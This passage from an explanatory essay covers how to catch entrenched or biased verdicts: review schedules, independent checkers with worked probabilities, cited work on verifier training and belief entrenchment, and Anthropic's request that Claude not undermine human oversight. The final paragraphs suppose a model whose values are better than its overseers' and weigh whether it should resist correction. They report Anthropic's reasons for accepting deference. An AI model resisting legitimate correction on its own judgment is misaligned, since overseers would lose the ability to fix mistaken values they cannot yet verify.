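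Strict conditions also have a drawback. If the official running the disease programmes will reconsider only when new medical data arrive, she will never reconsider a mistake about the value of rescuing people with certainty. A fixed review date avoids this because nobody has to recognise the error first. But each review takes time, and people who have planned around the verdict have to live with the possibility that it will change.

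#### A check that does not share the bias

A review by the same judge, or by a copy of the same model, will usually repeat the original mistake. Suppose again that the settled verdict has a 40% chance of being wrong, and that a copy of the judge never objects. The copy's review leaves the chance at 40%. An independent reviewer who is right 70% of the time will object to 70% of wrong verdicts and 30% of right ones. If she objects, the chance that the verdict is wrong rises to about 61%, and if she agrees, it falls to 22%. However, she also challenges 18 correct verdicts in every 100 cases, which someone must take the time to defend.

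In mathematics, such checks are fairly easy to find. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses an outside tool to check a model's answers before they count towards the majority. *TRUER* (2026) warns that a checker trained on the model's own consensus can inherit its errors. It proposes training the checker on separate problems with known answers, with extra attention to cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. This requires reliable answers, which are missing when two framings of a moral question conflict. Asking a different language model may not help much, since Kohli found that nine models were worth only about two independent votes.

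Some warning signs can be detected without knowing the correct answers. *Martingale Score* (2025) defines belief entrenchment as a systematic tendency to move further towards what one already believes, whatever the evidence. If a model is 70% confident before it reasons about a question, then on average it should be 70% confident afterwards. New arguments will sometimes raise its confidence and sometimes lower it, but the direction should not be predictable. If answers that start at 70% typically end at 85%, something other than the evidence is probably pushing them up. This test can catch a verdict while it is becoming entrenched, but it can miss one that already is, because a model that starts at 99% and stays there passes.

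Human correction is the main outside check on the values of AI systems. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that training is imperfect and could leave a model with mistaken values that the model doesn't notice. Anthropic therefore asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, even if Claude's own ethical reasoning seems to favour doing so. Claude may still voice disagreement and refuse to take part in things it considers wrong.

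People are only a partly independent check on a model, since they are prone to framing effects and models learn from what people write. An overseer who has always thought about a question in terms of "killing" may see nothing to correct in a model that does the same. If the model is right and people are wrong, deferring to them may mean accepting a correction that makes its values worse. Anthropic acknowledges and accepts this risk, on the grounds that nobody can yet verify a model's values well enough to know when to trust it to resist correction.
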